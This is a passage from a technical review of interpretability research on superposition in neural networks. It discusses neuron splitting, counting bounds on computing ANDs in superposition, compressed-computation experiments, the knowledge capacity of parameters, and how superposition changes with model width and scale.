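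Random splitting thus achieved nearly half of the gain without any knowledge of the features. Kong and colleagues say it works because it breaks up collisions. Two clauses collide fully in a neuron only if it receives all eight of their inputs. After a random split, each half-neuron has about a 1 in 256 chance of receiving all eight. There are twice as many half-neurons as there were neurons, so full collisions fall to about 1/128 of their earlier number. But a random split can also separate the inputs of a single clause. If each of the eight neurons divides its inputs into random equal halves, about 43 per cent of clauses have no half-neuron that receives all four of their inputs. This may be why random splitting did worse than splitting by clause.

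The original network may not have been short of neurons. Kong and colleagues count each clause as one feature, so the network had eight neurons for eight features. Each neuron could have added up the four inputs of one clause and fired only when all four were on, which should have been enough to solve the task. If so, the low accuracy was due more to the arrangement that training found than to the limits of eight neurons. Splitting may have worked by undoing accidental sharing. *Incidental polysemanticity* similarly proposes duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise and continuing training, in the hope that each copy specialises in one feature.

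Other results fit the scarcity explanation better. With eight clauses, splitting neurons helped less when the original network had more of them. With eight neurons, the benefit grew with the number of clauses up to about 16 and then levelled off. Splitting also increased the features' total capacity and made the neurons' weights less similar, and both changes correlated with the gains in accuracy. Some of that correlation is built in, however, because two halves of a neuron that share no inputs necessarily have perpendicular weights.

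Splitting also helped on image classification, sometimes doubling accuracy in very small networks. Grouping inputs by their apparent features did no better than grouping them at random, so either the method failed to find the real features or keeping each feature's inputs together mattered little. A control with as many neurons and nonzero weights, but with overlapping inputs, generally did worse, so the extra neurons alone do not explain the improvement. All of these networks were small, and none was a transformer.

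### Telling the explanations apart

To distinguish a shortage of dimensions from the other causes of overlap, researchers would need to widen the model while keeping the data and task fixed, and measure both overlap and loss. The explanations predict different results for a fixed set of features.

| Cause of the sharing | Effect of more width on overlap | Effect of more width on loss |
|---|---|---|
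| Scarce dimensions | Falls towards zero as m approaches n | Falls, then levels off |
| Rotated perpendicular code | None, since overlap is already zero | None |
| Accidents of the starting weights | Falls slowly, with some shared neurons left until m is near n²/4 | Almost none |
| Correlated features | Falls | Falls by about $s_{m+1}$ for each dimension, which may be tiny |
| A few continuous quantities | None, since all the vectors still lie in the same small space | None |

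*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports a similar test on small networks. As the number of neurons grew, the loss fell and more neurons became dedicated to a single feature. Once neurons outnumbered features, the loss fell much more slowly, and extra neurons mainly increased the number of dedicated ones. We would expect this pattern if features share neurons because neurons are scarce. Many neurons became dedicated even before there were enough for every feature, which is consistent with a network giving the most important features their own neurons first.

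In a language model, the average overlap could stay the same even if dimensions were scarce, because a wider model may use its new dimensions to represent features that the narrower one dropped. The comparison therefore has to follow the same features in both models and measure their overlap against that of random directions at each width. Holding the number of nonzero weights fixed, as Kong and colleagues did, would help distinguish a shortage of dimensions from a shortage of parameters. Finding the same features in two models is harder, because the latents of a sparse autoencoder depend on the size of its dictionary. Testing properties that researchers can label in advance, such as the compound words Gurnee and colleagues used, would avoid that problem.

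## Storing features compared with computing on them

A feature in an activation vector has no effect until a later layer computes something from it. A network can therefore be short of dimensions to store features or short of weights to compute new ones. Superposition concerns the dimensions, but the compression argument depends on a shortage of weights.

Networks can share neurons among computations as well as among stored features. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Since

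$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

a separate circuit for each input takes two neurons. The network had fewer neurons than inputs, and when the inputs were sparse it used each neuron for several of them. Shi and colleagues describe one way in which it limited the interference. An input that wrongly raised another input's output also activated a neuron that lowered that output, and a final ReLU turned the negative result into zero.

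### Counting the tasks a network can do

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) compared what a network needs to store on-off features with what it needs to compute them. In their main task, a network receives n input features, at most two of which are active, and has to produce n′ new ones. Each new feature is the AND of two inputs, so it is on only when both are on. Storing the n′ results takes a width on the order of log n′, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its width. Computing them takes on the order of n′ log n′ bits of parameters.

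The proof counts tasks. Fix a list of n′ pairs of inputs. The network could deliver their ANDs in any of n′! orders, and the order matters to the next layer, which expects to find a particular feature in a particular place. Now suppose that a single architecture can produce every order, given the right parameters. Someone who received only the parameters could run the network on n′ test inputs, each with one pair switched on, see which output responded to each, and write down the order. Two different orders therefore need different parameters, and most orders need at least

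$$\log_2(n'!)\approx n'\log_2(n'/e)$$

bits. Three ANDs have six possible orders, so specifying one takes three bits. A million ANDs take 18.5 million bits.

Allowing mistakes lowers the minimum only modestly. If the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the test inputs, Adler and Shavit consider only orders that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2ε of those inputs. The network's answers are then closer to the correct order than to any other order considered, so its parameters still identify the order. At least ((1 − 2ε)n′)! orders remain. With a million ANDs and errors on a tenth of the test inputs, the minimum falls from 18.5 to 14.5 million bits.

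The limit on width follows from the limit on parameters. A network with ℓ layers, each an m × m matrix with b bits per weight, has bℓm² bits, so it needs

$$m \ge \sqrt{\frac{n'\log_2(n'/e)}{b\,\ell}}$$

For a fixed depth and precision, the width must grow at least as fast as √(n′ log n′). With 16-bit weights and one layer, the minimum width rises from 1,075 for a million ANDs to about 12,500 for a hundred million, while log n′ grows by only a third. Under this formula, a network with four times as many layers can be half as wide. The computation requires a minimum number of weights, which limits the width only because a layer's width determines how many weights it has.

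The bound applies to an architecture that can carry out every task in a family. Adler and Shavit stress that it gives no minimum for any particular function. Alphabetical order, for instance, follows from a short rule. The counting argument shows only that most orders have no such rule, so a network would need to store any of those orders more or less item by item to reproduce it.

Because requiring the outputs in a particular order may seem artificial, Adler and Shavit also treat the case in which only the choice of pairs matters. Ten thousand inputs form about 50 million pairs, and specifying which million of them to compute takes about 7.1 million bits if the network makes no errors. If it may make some errors, the minimum they prove is proportional to n′, without the logarithm. In either case, the network needs parameters because the task is arbitrary.

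This makes it hard to apply the bound to a trained language model, which computes one function. Adler and Shavit suggest considering the functions that the same architecture would learn from every reordering of a corpus of r words. If those functions differed enough, the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits. They don't attempt a proof, and a model with fewer bits might learn very similar functions from many of the reorderings.

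Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the bound. In the simplest version, each AND has its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs connect to every neuron in the set. Each neuron adds its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 if both inputs are on and 0 if only one is. The sets overlap, which causes interference, but averaging over a set and rounding the result removes it. An input that takes part in many ANDs would connect to too many neurons, so they handle such inputs differently. The complete network has width of order √n′ log n′ and gives exact answers, so its outputs can feed another network of the same kind without errors building up.

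That result relies on very few inputs being active. For k active inputs, the width grows by a factor of order k2ᵏ log n. With the 41 active features in the earlier examples, k2ᵏ alone is about 90 trillion. The construction shows that the bound can nearly be reached for extremely sparse inputs, but it doesn't indicate how many features a real layer could compute.

### One neuron for many ANDs

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) examines how to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, with output ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so 10,000 inputs require about 50 million neurons.

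Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it an offset of −1, so it responds when at least two inputs in its subset are on. They read the AND of inputs a and b by averaging all the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose there are 4,096 neurons, and each connects to each of the 10,000 inputs with probability 0.1. Each neuron then has about 1,000 inputs and helps to read about 500,000 pairs, and about 41 neurons connect to both of any two inputs a and b. If only a and b are active, all 41 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If a is active with some other input c instead, only the neurons that also connect to c respond, which is about a tenth of the 41, so the average is about 0.1. If only c and another input d are active, about one neuron in a hundred responds. A threshold of ½ separates these cases unless more than half of the 41 neurons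 connect to c, which is very unlikely.

This method quickly becomes less efficient as more inputs are active. With 41 inputs on, including a but not b, a typical neuron in the group also connects to four other active inputs, so the average is about 4 when it should be 0. Bringing it back to 0.1 requires a connection probability of 0.0025. To keep 41 neurons for each pair, the layer would need about 6.6 million neurons, which reduces the saving over 50 million neurons from a factor of 12,000 to a factor of eight.

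Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active inputs, the number of neurons need only grow as the eighth power of log n. But Shi and colleagues point out that (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion when n is a million. If the inputs are also in superposition, the required width is of order √n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in small language models look rather like this construction. Detecting "social security", for example, requires an AND of two neighbouring tokens, which several shared neurons compute together. The resemblance suggests that the scheme may be relevant to real models, though it doesn't show that they learned the same one.

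A layer can provide these ANDs without training. Hänni and colleagues show that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair from a sufficiently wide layer with random, normally distributed weights and no offsets. For inputs a and b, the neurons can be divided into those whose weights from a and b have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. When both inputs are on and the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the first group has an average output of about 0.80 and the second about 0.33. When only one input is on, both groups average 0.40. Subtracting the second average from the first therefore gives a positive number only when a and b are both on.

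Hänni and colleagues warn that when a probe successfully reads a combination of two features, it may be detecting something the layer contains by chance and no later layer uses. Counting readable combinations can therefore greatly overstate how much a network has learned to compute.

### Why the narrow networks do not contradict the bound

Computing all pairs gives n′ = n(n − 1)/2 outputs, so a width of order √n is about the fourth root of n′, far below Adler and Shavit's limit of √(n′ log n′). The limit still stands, because the all-pairs task leaves no choice of pairs to specify, and the connections can be random.

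The bits become necessary when something has to select from the results. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which uses the all-pairs task as a toy model, notes that the readout makes the network effectively two layers deep. A layer that takes few bits to specify can make all 50 million ANDs available, but if the next layer needs a particular million of them, its weights have to specify which ones and in what order, which takes about 25.6 million bits.

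Shi and colleagues rule out approximation as the reason the narrow networks suffice. If a reading's error is always below ½, rounding it to 0 or 1 with a threshold makes it exact.

Errors matter more when computations follow one another. Hänni and colleagues show that a linear probe can sometimes separate each of two features even though no layer of neurons could make their AND linearly separable, because the gap between "on" and "off" may be arbitrarily small. A layer that only passes features along can tolerate imprecise readings, but one that computes with them needs a clear gap. Their deeper networks therefore alternate layers that compute with layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1. Such a network can imitate any logical circuit with n gates in each layer at a width of order n^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors and for a fixed number of active features. This width is above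 the √(n log n) that the counting argument requires. Shi and colleagues note that the source gives only a proof sketch of this result, with supporting material in draft.

### Whether training finds shared computations

These constructions show what suitable weights could do, but gradient descent might never find such weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network that seemed to learn them. Its 100 inputs were mostly zero and otherwise lay between −1 and 1, and for each input x it had to output x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix gave each input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and the network's outputs were read out along the same directions. The residual stream carried x to the output, and a single layer of 50 neurons had to compute the 100 ReLUs.

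Suppose a network uses one neuron for each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. Each ignored feature adds an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, since half of its values are negative and need no ReLU. Averaged over all 100 features, the error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that its neurons were computing more than 50 functions. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

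Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random directions. A hundred such directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the stream returns each input with small amounts of the others mixed in. The neurons have to correct this as well as supply the ReLUs. Algebraically, the task is the same as training a plain layer of neurons to produce

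$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$$

where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. Bhagat and colleagues could then vary M. When they set it to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing and then fine-tuned without it immediately fell back to the simple solution's loss. When they made M larger, the loss fell until the entries had a typical size of about 0.03, and then rose again. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50-dimensional subspace where M had its largest eigenvalues.

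So the network was benefiting from a linear term that nobody had intended to include. This explanation is incomplete, because weights that Bhagat and colleagues constructed from M alone beat the simple solution but not the trained network. Shi and colleagues also note that the curves come from single runs. Still, the advantage disappears at M = 0, which is hard to reconcile with the original interpretation.

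Changing the loss did produce a solution in which features share neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) kept the 50 neurons and 100 inputs, each active with probability 0.02, but removed the residual stream and with it the mixing term. When trained on squared error, the network computed half of the features perfectly and did not compute the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Heimersheim is a co-author of all three papers.

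Raising errors to the fourth power gives more weight to large errors than squaring does. One error of 1 and four errors of ½ have the same total square, 1, but the fourth powers total 1 for the single error and ¼ for the four smaller ones, so spreading the error out cuts the loss to a quarter. To measure the spread, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half of the features have no error and the rest have equal errors. It was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 under the five higher exponents they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

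Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does it. Each feature activates a set of five to seven neurons, 5.5 on average, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features, 10.9 on average. Dividing features per neuron by neurons per feature gives 10.9/5.5, or about 2, which matches the ratio of 100 features to 50 neurons. Researchers lack this count for language models. The set alone identifies the feature. When they moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the second feature became the strongest output in every pair they tested. The outputs are all somewhat too small, because shrinking them also reduces the interference with inactive features.

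Like the all-pairs task, this is computation in superposition with a very short description. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the incoming weights with two values, one for neurons in a feature's set and one for the rest, and calculated the outgoing weights from these by a standard formula with one adjustable scale. This raised the loss by only 13 per cent, whereas the simple solution had 28 times the trained network's loss. Sets they designed themselves, with little overlap, worked as well as the sets that training had found. The network therefore needed almost no specific information, which makes sense because it applies the same function to every feature.

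The experiment also shows that a network can be short of neurons without showing superposition, and that the loss function can determine whether it learns to share them. Under squared error, each additional neuron would have let the network compute one more feature, yet the network didn't share neurons between features. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network did share neurons under squared error, possibly because it had a ReLU on its outputs that could remove negative interference, while the compressed-computation network had a linear readout that removed none. Language models are trained with a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct token, so neither result carries over directly.

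Some other evidence suggests that training can find shared computations. Adler and Shavit's method routes inputs through shared sets of neurons, and they report that later work by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found this method in small trained networks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention a network by Gibson that learned similar binary codes for identifying active inputs. The evidence for language models is less direct. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 Small in which slightly changing an activation vector hardly altered the output, as if later layers were correcting small errors. They call this weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites further perturbation experiments, by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, that suggest error correction for specific features in large language models.

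### Neurons, parameters and the shape of a model

If weights limit computation and width limits storage, changing a model's shape should separate the two limits. In *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, Katta (2024) builds an argument on this and on Kaplan and colleagues' observation that a transformer's performance depends mainly on its number of parameters and very little on how they are divided between width and depth. He compares two models with the same number of parameters, where Model B has twice the width of Model A and a quarter of its layers.

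| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (approximately) | m²ℓ | m²ℓ |
| Neurons per layer | m | 2m |
| Layers | ℓ | ℓ/4 |
| Neurons in total | mℓ | mℓ/2 |
| Features in total | F | F |
| Features per layer | F/ℓ | 4F/ℓ |
| Features per neuron | F/(mℓ) | 2F/(mℓ) |

The models perform equally well, so Katta assumes that they have learned the same F features. Model B then has to fit twice as many features into each neuron. According to a result from compressed sensing, the number of features that fit into each dimension depends on how rarely the features are active, which is a property of the text and therefore the same for both models. Katta concludes that two claims cannot both be true: that superposition within layers fully explains how models represent features, and that equally good models trained on the same data learn the same features.

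The contradiction is less strict than this suggests, because Katta treats the maximum set by the compressed-sensing result as the number of features a model actually has. If each feature is active with probability p, the maximum is of order 1/(p ln(1/p)) features per dimension, or about 22 at p = 0.01, ignoring a constant factor. If Model A is well below this limit, Model B can hold twice as many features per dimension, and the only consequence is more interference.

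The table also assumes that each feature belongs to one layer, which is doubtful for a transformer. The residual stream carries a feature through all later layers unless one of them removes it. At the extreme, if every layer carries all F features, Model A has F/m features per dimension and Model B has only F/(2m), so the wider model has less superposition instead of more. With 64 million features, a width of 4,096 and 64 layers, Katta's assumption gives 244 features per dimension in Model A and 488 in Model B. If every layer carries every feature, the figures are 15,625 and about 7,800. We cannot tell from this argument which model has more superposition until we know how long features stay in the stream.

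Computations can also span several layers. Braun and colleagues repeated their experiment with the 50 neurons split equally between two layers, and found that individual features relied on neurons in both. The network had the same random directions and residual stream as the original, so the mixing term may have influenced this result too. Katta considers spreading features across layers as a possible solution, but argues that it would help only if the number of features grew faster than the number of neurons.

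His starting point is also only roughly true. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* fits the loss of language models with separate terms for width m and depth ℓ, proportional to 1/m^0.98 and 1/ℓ^1.15. Going from Model A to Model B would about halve the width term and multiply the depth term by almost five, so the total stays the same only if Model A's width term is about eight times its depth term. Some pairs of models meet this condition, with Model A too narrow and Model B too shallow, but equal parameter counts do not guarantee equal loss.

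Katta's central observation holds despite these objections, and the counting argument helps to explain it. He remarks that the number of features would scale with the number of parameters if the capacity of a layer of width m grew with m² instead of m. Adler and Shavit's limit on computed features has nearly this form, since a layer can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. Summed over the layers, this limit is almost the same for Model A and Model B. If performance depends on how many features a model can compute, then models of different shapes should perform similarly even though they differ in how many features they can hold at once.

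### Bits of knowledge per parameter

Researchers can measure what a model's weights can store by testing its recall of facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained transformers from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the employer determined the city where they worked. These details and a pronoun amount to about 48 bits per person. No rule predicts the random details, so a model that answers correctly must have stored them.

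Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times. The 2-bit figure held across a range of widths and depths, and even for transformers without the layers of neurons that normally follow attention. For facts of this kind, capacity therefore depends on the number of parameters rather than the model's shape.

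A network can store separate cases compactly. Including the bits needed for the names, the trained models used fewer than 30 parameters per person. The simplest lookup design, which needs one direction to read and another to write for each person, would take 1,536 weights per person in a model of width 768. The trained models must therefore have shared most of their weights among many people.

Further experiments suggest that the limit is on the total information in the weights. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each left the capacity unchanged, while rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, but its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. Among models that saw each useful fact 100 times in training, the capacity for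 those facts also fell by a factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the training text was junk.

Later estimates are somewhat higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues that separated memorization from generalization and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. The 2026 paper treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range.

Whether a model reaches this limit in practice depends on what it has to store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. A model may have more than enough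 parameters for common knowledge but too few for facts it has seen only a few times.

### Width for holding, weights for computing

Storing features and computing on them have very different requirements as the number of features grows. The next table uses the earlier estimate for a threshold readout with 41 active features and Adler and Shavit's minimum for ANDs in an arbitrary order. The last column assumes transformer layers of width 4,096 that store 2 bits per parameter, although Allen-Zhu and Li measured that rate for facts, not computations.

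| Features | Width needed to hold them | Bits needed to compute them | Layers needed to store those bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,600 | 18.5 million | 0.05 |
| 1 billion | 3,400 | 28.5 billion | 71 |

Increasing the number of features a thousandfold hardly changes the width a model needs to hold them, but computing them then takes 71 layers instead of a small part of one. Holding features is limited by width relative to the number of features active at once, while computing many unrelated features, or storing many unrelated facts, is limited by the number of parameters.

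Overlapping directions in an activation vector are therefore evidence about room in the activations, whereas the compression argument depends on a shortage of parameters. A model's activations could be crowded while its weights had spare capacity if many features were active at once but a few simple rules produced them all. A model could also fill its weights without crowding its activations if it had to learn a vast number of unrelated facts, only a few of which mattered for any given text. Language models may well be short of parameters, but superposition does not establish this. The case for it rests on how much arbitrary information their weights can store.

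## Whether larger models show less superposition

The compression argument is about large, capable models, so it holds only if the shortage of representational capacity persists as models grow. Measuring superposition at several model sizes might test this, though different parts of the argument require different results.

### Three conflicting predictions

If superposition reliably measures how short a model is of representational capacity, it should fall when the model gets wider and the number of features it needs stays the same. Each feature can then have a larger share of a dimension.

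Superposition should also fall if a network replaces stored cases with a compact procedure. A network that stores the solutions to a thousand mazes needs features that distinguish the mazes, whereas one that has learned a procedure for solving them needs only features such as "wall", "junction" and "dead end". Learning the procedure would reduce the number of features per dimension, even if the network's width stayed the same.

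If networks learn procedures because they lack representational capacity, even the largest models must still lack it. Superposition, as the sign of that shortage, would have to persist as models grow.

If superposition fell as models grew, that would support the claim that it tracks scarcity of capacity, and it would be consistent with models replacing stored cases with general procedures. But it would also undercut the argument by suggesting that the pressure to compress is weakest in the largest models. The fall alone would not show whether these models had gained room or had less to store. If superposition stayed high, the pressure might still be there, but there would be no evidence that it had reduced what the models store.

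### One vocabulary at two widths

The effect of width is easiest to see in the language-model head, because the vocabulary fixes the number of directions in advance. For example, we can treat each of 50,000 tokens as a feature and compare a head of width 768 with one of width 12,288.

| Measure | Width 768 | Width 12,288 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens with a direction | 100% | 100% | None |
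| Tokens in excess of dimensions | 49,232 | 37,712 | 23% lower |
| Tokens per dimension | 65 | 4.1 | 16 times lower |
| Mean squared overlap, random directions | 0.00130 | 0.000081 | 16 times lower |
| Mean squared overlap, best arrangement | 0.00128 | 0.000061 | 21 times lower |
| Highest possible average capacity per token | 0.015 | 0.25 | 16 times higher |

The figures for the best arrangement come from the Welch bound. By most of these measures, the wider head has far less superposition than the narrower one. But it still has superposition, because it represents about four tokens per dimension and would have to be about four times as wide to give every token a perpendicular direction.

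### How loss depends on width

The main study of superposition and model size is *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore. They adapted the toy model of Elhage and colleagues so that features differed in frequency instead of importance. Feature i was active with probability $p_i$, at a strength between 0 and 2, and by default an average of one feature was active at a time. Some networks had 1,000 features and up to 100 dimensions, and others had 10,240 features and up to 1,024 dimensions.

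Liu, Liu and Gore used weight decay to vary superposition without changing the data. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so a feature keeps its direction only if representing it helps enough to offset the shrinkage. They also tried negative values, which push the length of every direction towards 1. Networks represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions when decay was positive and strong enough, and all of the features when it was negative. The lengths clustered near 0 and near 1, so the share of directions longer than ½ was a good measure of how many features a network represented.

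When superposition is weak, the network reads the most frequent features almost perfectly and drops the others. Nearly all the loss then comes from dropped features that turn up in the input:

$$L \approx \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i\ \text{dropped}} p_i$$

The factor 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. How quickly the loss falls as the width $m$ grows depends on how common the dropped features are. If the frequency $p_i$ of feature $i$ is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with α above 1, the loss falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 per cent.

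When superposition is strong, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from interference between them. The loss grows with the squared overlaps between directions, which average about 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width halves the loss. In networks with 10,240 features, the fitted exponent for the fall in loss with width was 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 when they fell linearly.

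The exponent rises if a few features are much more common than the rest. Only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps near the minimum, so the rarer features crowd together and overlap more. Liu, Liu and Gore found that the exponent was approximately

$$\max\{1,\; 2(\alpha-1)\}$$

This rule summarises their experiments. They could explain both extremes but did not derive where the change between them occurs.

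Among networks of the same width trained on the same data, those with more superposition had lower loss. This counts against using the level of superposition to measure how short of capacity a network is, because limited width hurt the networks with the least superposition most.

Word frequencies roughly follow a power law with α = 1, so the tenth most common token appears about a tenth as often as the most common. If a model without superposition kept only as many tokens as it had dimensions, the missing tokens would make up about 37 per cent of ordinary text at width 768 and 12 per cent at width 12,288.

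### The heads of four model families

Liu, Liu and Gore then examined the output heads of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and the corresponding row of the head as its direction. No row had zero length, so they concluded that these models are in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between rows roughly followed 1/m, where m is the model's width, but the data were noisy, so the researchers did not fit a line.

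They also argued that overlap should affect a language model's loss in the same way as the toy model's. Suppose the final activation vector has length 1 and points exactly along $w_i$, the row of the correct token. The loss is then

$$L=\ln\Big[1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{\,w_i\cdot w_j/|w_i|\;-\;|w_i|}\Big]$$

For small overlaps, each exponential expands into a term proportional to the overlap and a smaller one proportional to its square. Positive and negative overlaps largely cancel in the linear terms, but not completely, because tokens that can continue the same sentence, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like", tend to have similar rows. Liu, Liu and Gore treat the remainder as a property of the language that does not depend on width. The squared terms cannot cancel, so their contribution to the loss should fall as 1/m.

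To test this, they measured the loss of each model on four collections of text and fitted

$$L=\frac{C}{m^{a}}+L_0$$

with the same C and a throughout but a separate constant $L_0$ for each combination of family and text. The fit has 18 parameters and gives an exponent a of 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. At 0.91, widening a model from 768 to 12,288 dimensions would reduce the width-dependent part of its loss about twelvefold, compared with sixteenfold at exactly 1.

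The downward trend in overlaps suggests that wider models use their extra dimensions to spread the tokens out. If tokens were combinations of a fixed set of, say, 500 underlying features, their rows would lie in 500 dimensions, and the mean squared overlap would stay near 1/500 or above however wide the model became. The trend does not show that training reduced interference, since random rows would follow 1/m too.

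A row of nonzero length does not show that the model represents the token well. The model has to score every token, and a rare token needs a row that keeps its score low in most contexts. Liu, Liu and Gore themselves suggest that the training loss may favour nonzero rows for this reason.

The exponent has another weakness as evidence about width, because wider models in these families also have more layers and many more parameters, and any of these could reduce the loss. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that some of the loss must come from the transformer layers, which their toy model omits. They argue that developers choose depth and width in proportions that keep the two sources of loss roughly equal, so the combined loss can follow 1/m even though width accounts for only part of it. Shi and colleagues note that the measurements support one interpretation of the head but do not identify what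 drives the loss throughout the network. The study did not measure the inner layers, which would have to hold either stored cases or a search.

### A rise before the fall

Negative weight decay forces the toy model to represent every feature. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied how many features the model represents when training minimises the reconstruction error. In their main experiment, all 10,000 features were equally frequent and 50 were active on average.

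In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. One group had directions of ordinary length, and the other had directions of almost zero length. As the width increased, more features joined the first group until every feature had a direction. Guo and colleagues describe this as a continuous phase transition from partial to full representation. They estimate that it happens at a width of about

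$$m^* \sim k\ln\frac{n}{k}$$

multiplied by a constant of order one, where k is the average number of active features. In this experiment, k ln(n/k) is about 265.

The transition occurs because dropping a feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width, while representing it causes less interference as the network widens. Below m\*, most of the loss comes from dropped features and falls slowly with width. Above m\*, the loss comes from interference and falls roughly as 1/m.

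Because the lengths vary, Guo and colleagues counted the represented features with the formula

$$r=\frac{\left(\sum_i |w_i|^2\right)^2}{\sum_i |w_i|^4}$$

If 300 directions have equal length and the rest have length zero, r is 300. The ratio r/m, the number of features per dimension, was above 1 at every width tested and highest near the transition. It rose with width at first because each new dimension made room for several new features. Once the network represented every feature, there were none left to add, so the ratio fell as width increased.

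Even with a fixed set of features, superposition does not always fall as width grows. A low ratio may come from a wide network with spare capacity or from a very narrow one that has dropped most of its features. The loss distinguishes the two cases.

The formula suggests that many language-model layers could be past the transition. With a million features, k ln(n/k) is about 410 if 41 are active and 1,400 if 164 are, both well below a width of 4,096. But the formula assumes that all features are equally frequent. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the transition moved to larger widths and the rarest features gained directions last. They studied only moderate differences in frequency, and concepts in real text differ far more, so even large models might still gain rare features if they were made wider.

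Guo and colleagues cite related evidence from language models. Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained narrow models to imitate a larger one and found that the loss stopped falling at a certain level when the width was below a critical value of the same form. Nobody has yet used sparse autoencoders to look for the transition itself in a language model.

### Overlap between facts

Evidence from inner layers comes from work on editing facts. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, wanted to know why language models break down after many edits to their weights. The editing methods they studied treat a layer of neurons as a memory. The activation vector for a subject, such as a person's name, acts as a key, and the layer's output weights turn it into information about that subject. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the keys for two subjects, an edit that changes the output for subject i also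 changes the output for subject j, by a fraction

$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{a_i^\top C^{-1}a_j}{a_i^\top C^{-1}a_i}$$

Here C is the covariance matrix of the keys. Its inverse rescales the space so that the keys vary equally in every direction. The edit does not change subject j if $\rho_{ij}$ is zero, and it changes both subjects equally if $\rho_{ij}$ is 1.

Hu and colleagues calculated this fraction for every pair among 128 subjects, in every layer of eleven models. Most values were close to zero and a few were large. To compare model sizes, they measured the kurtosis of the values in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families. Within each family, kurtosis tended to rise with size. Hu and colleagues interpret this as weaker superposition, and suggest that larger models have enough capacity to store facts in more nearly perpendicular directions.

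Kurtosis, which also appeared in the squaring model, depends on the shape of a distribution but not on how large the values are. If 1 per cent of pairs overlap by 0.5 or −0.5, in equal numbers, and the rest do not overlap, the kurtosis is 100. It would still be 100 if the overlaps were 0.05 or −0.05. Random directions have a kurtosis of about 3 at any width, so kurtosis would be about the same for the two heads described earlier, even though the mean squared overlap is sixteen times lower in one than in the other.

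The plots by Hu and colleagues are better evidence that typical overlaps shrank, because they show first-layer values more concentrated around zero in larger models. Kurtosis could still rise because some pairs overlapped heavily at every size. "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky", for example, had a first-layer value above 0.95 in all four models shown, from GPT-2 Small to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Hu and colleagues attribute this to related knowledge, since both men were native speakers of Russian. But the names also end in the same characters, as do "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which had a value of 1.00 in GPT-J. At the first layer, the model has done little to combine each token with its context, so some of this overlap may come from shared tokens.

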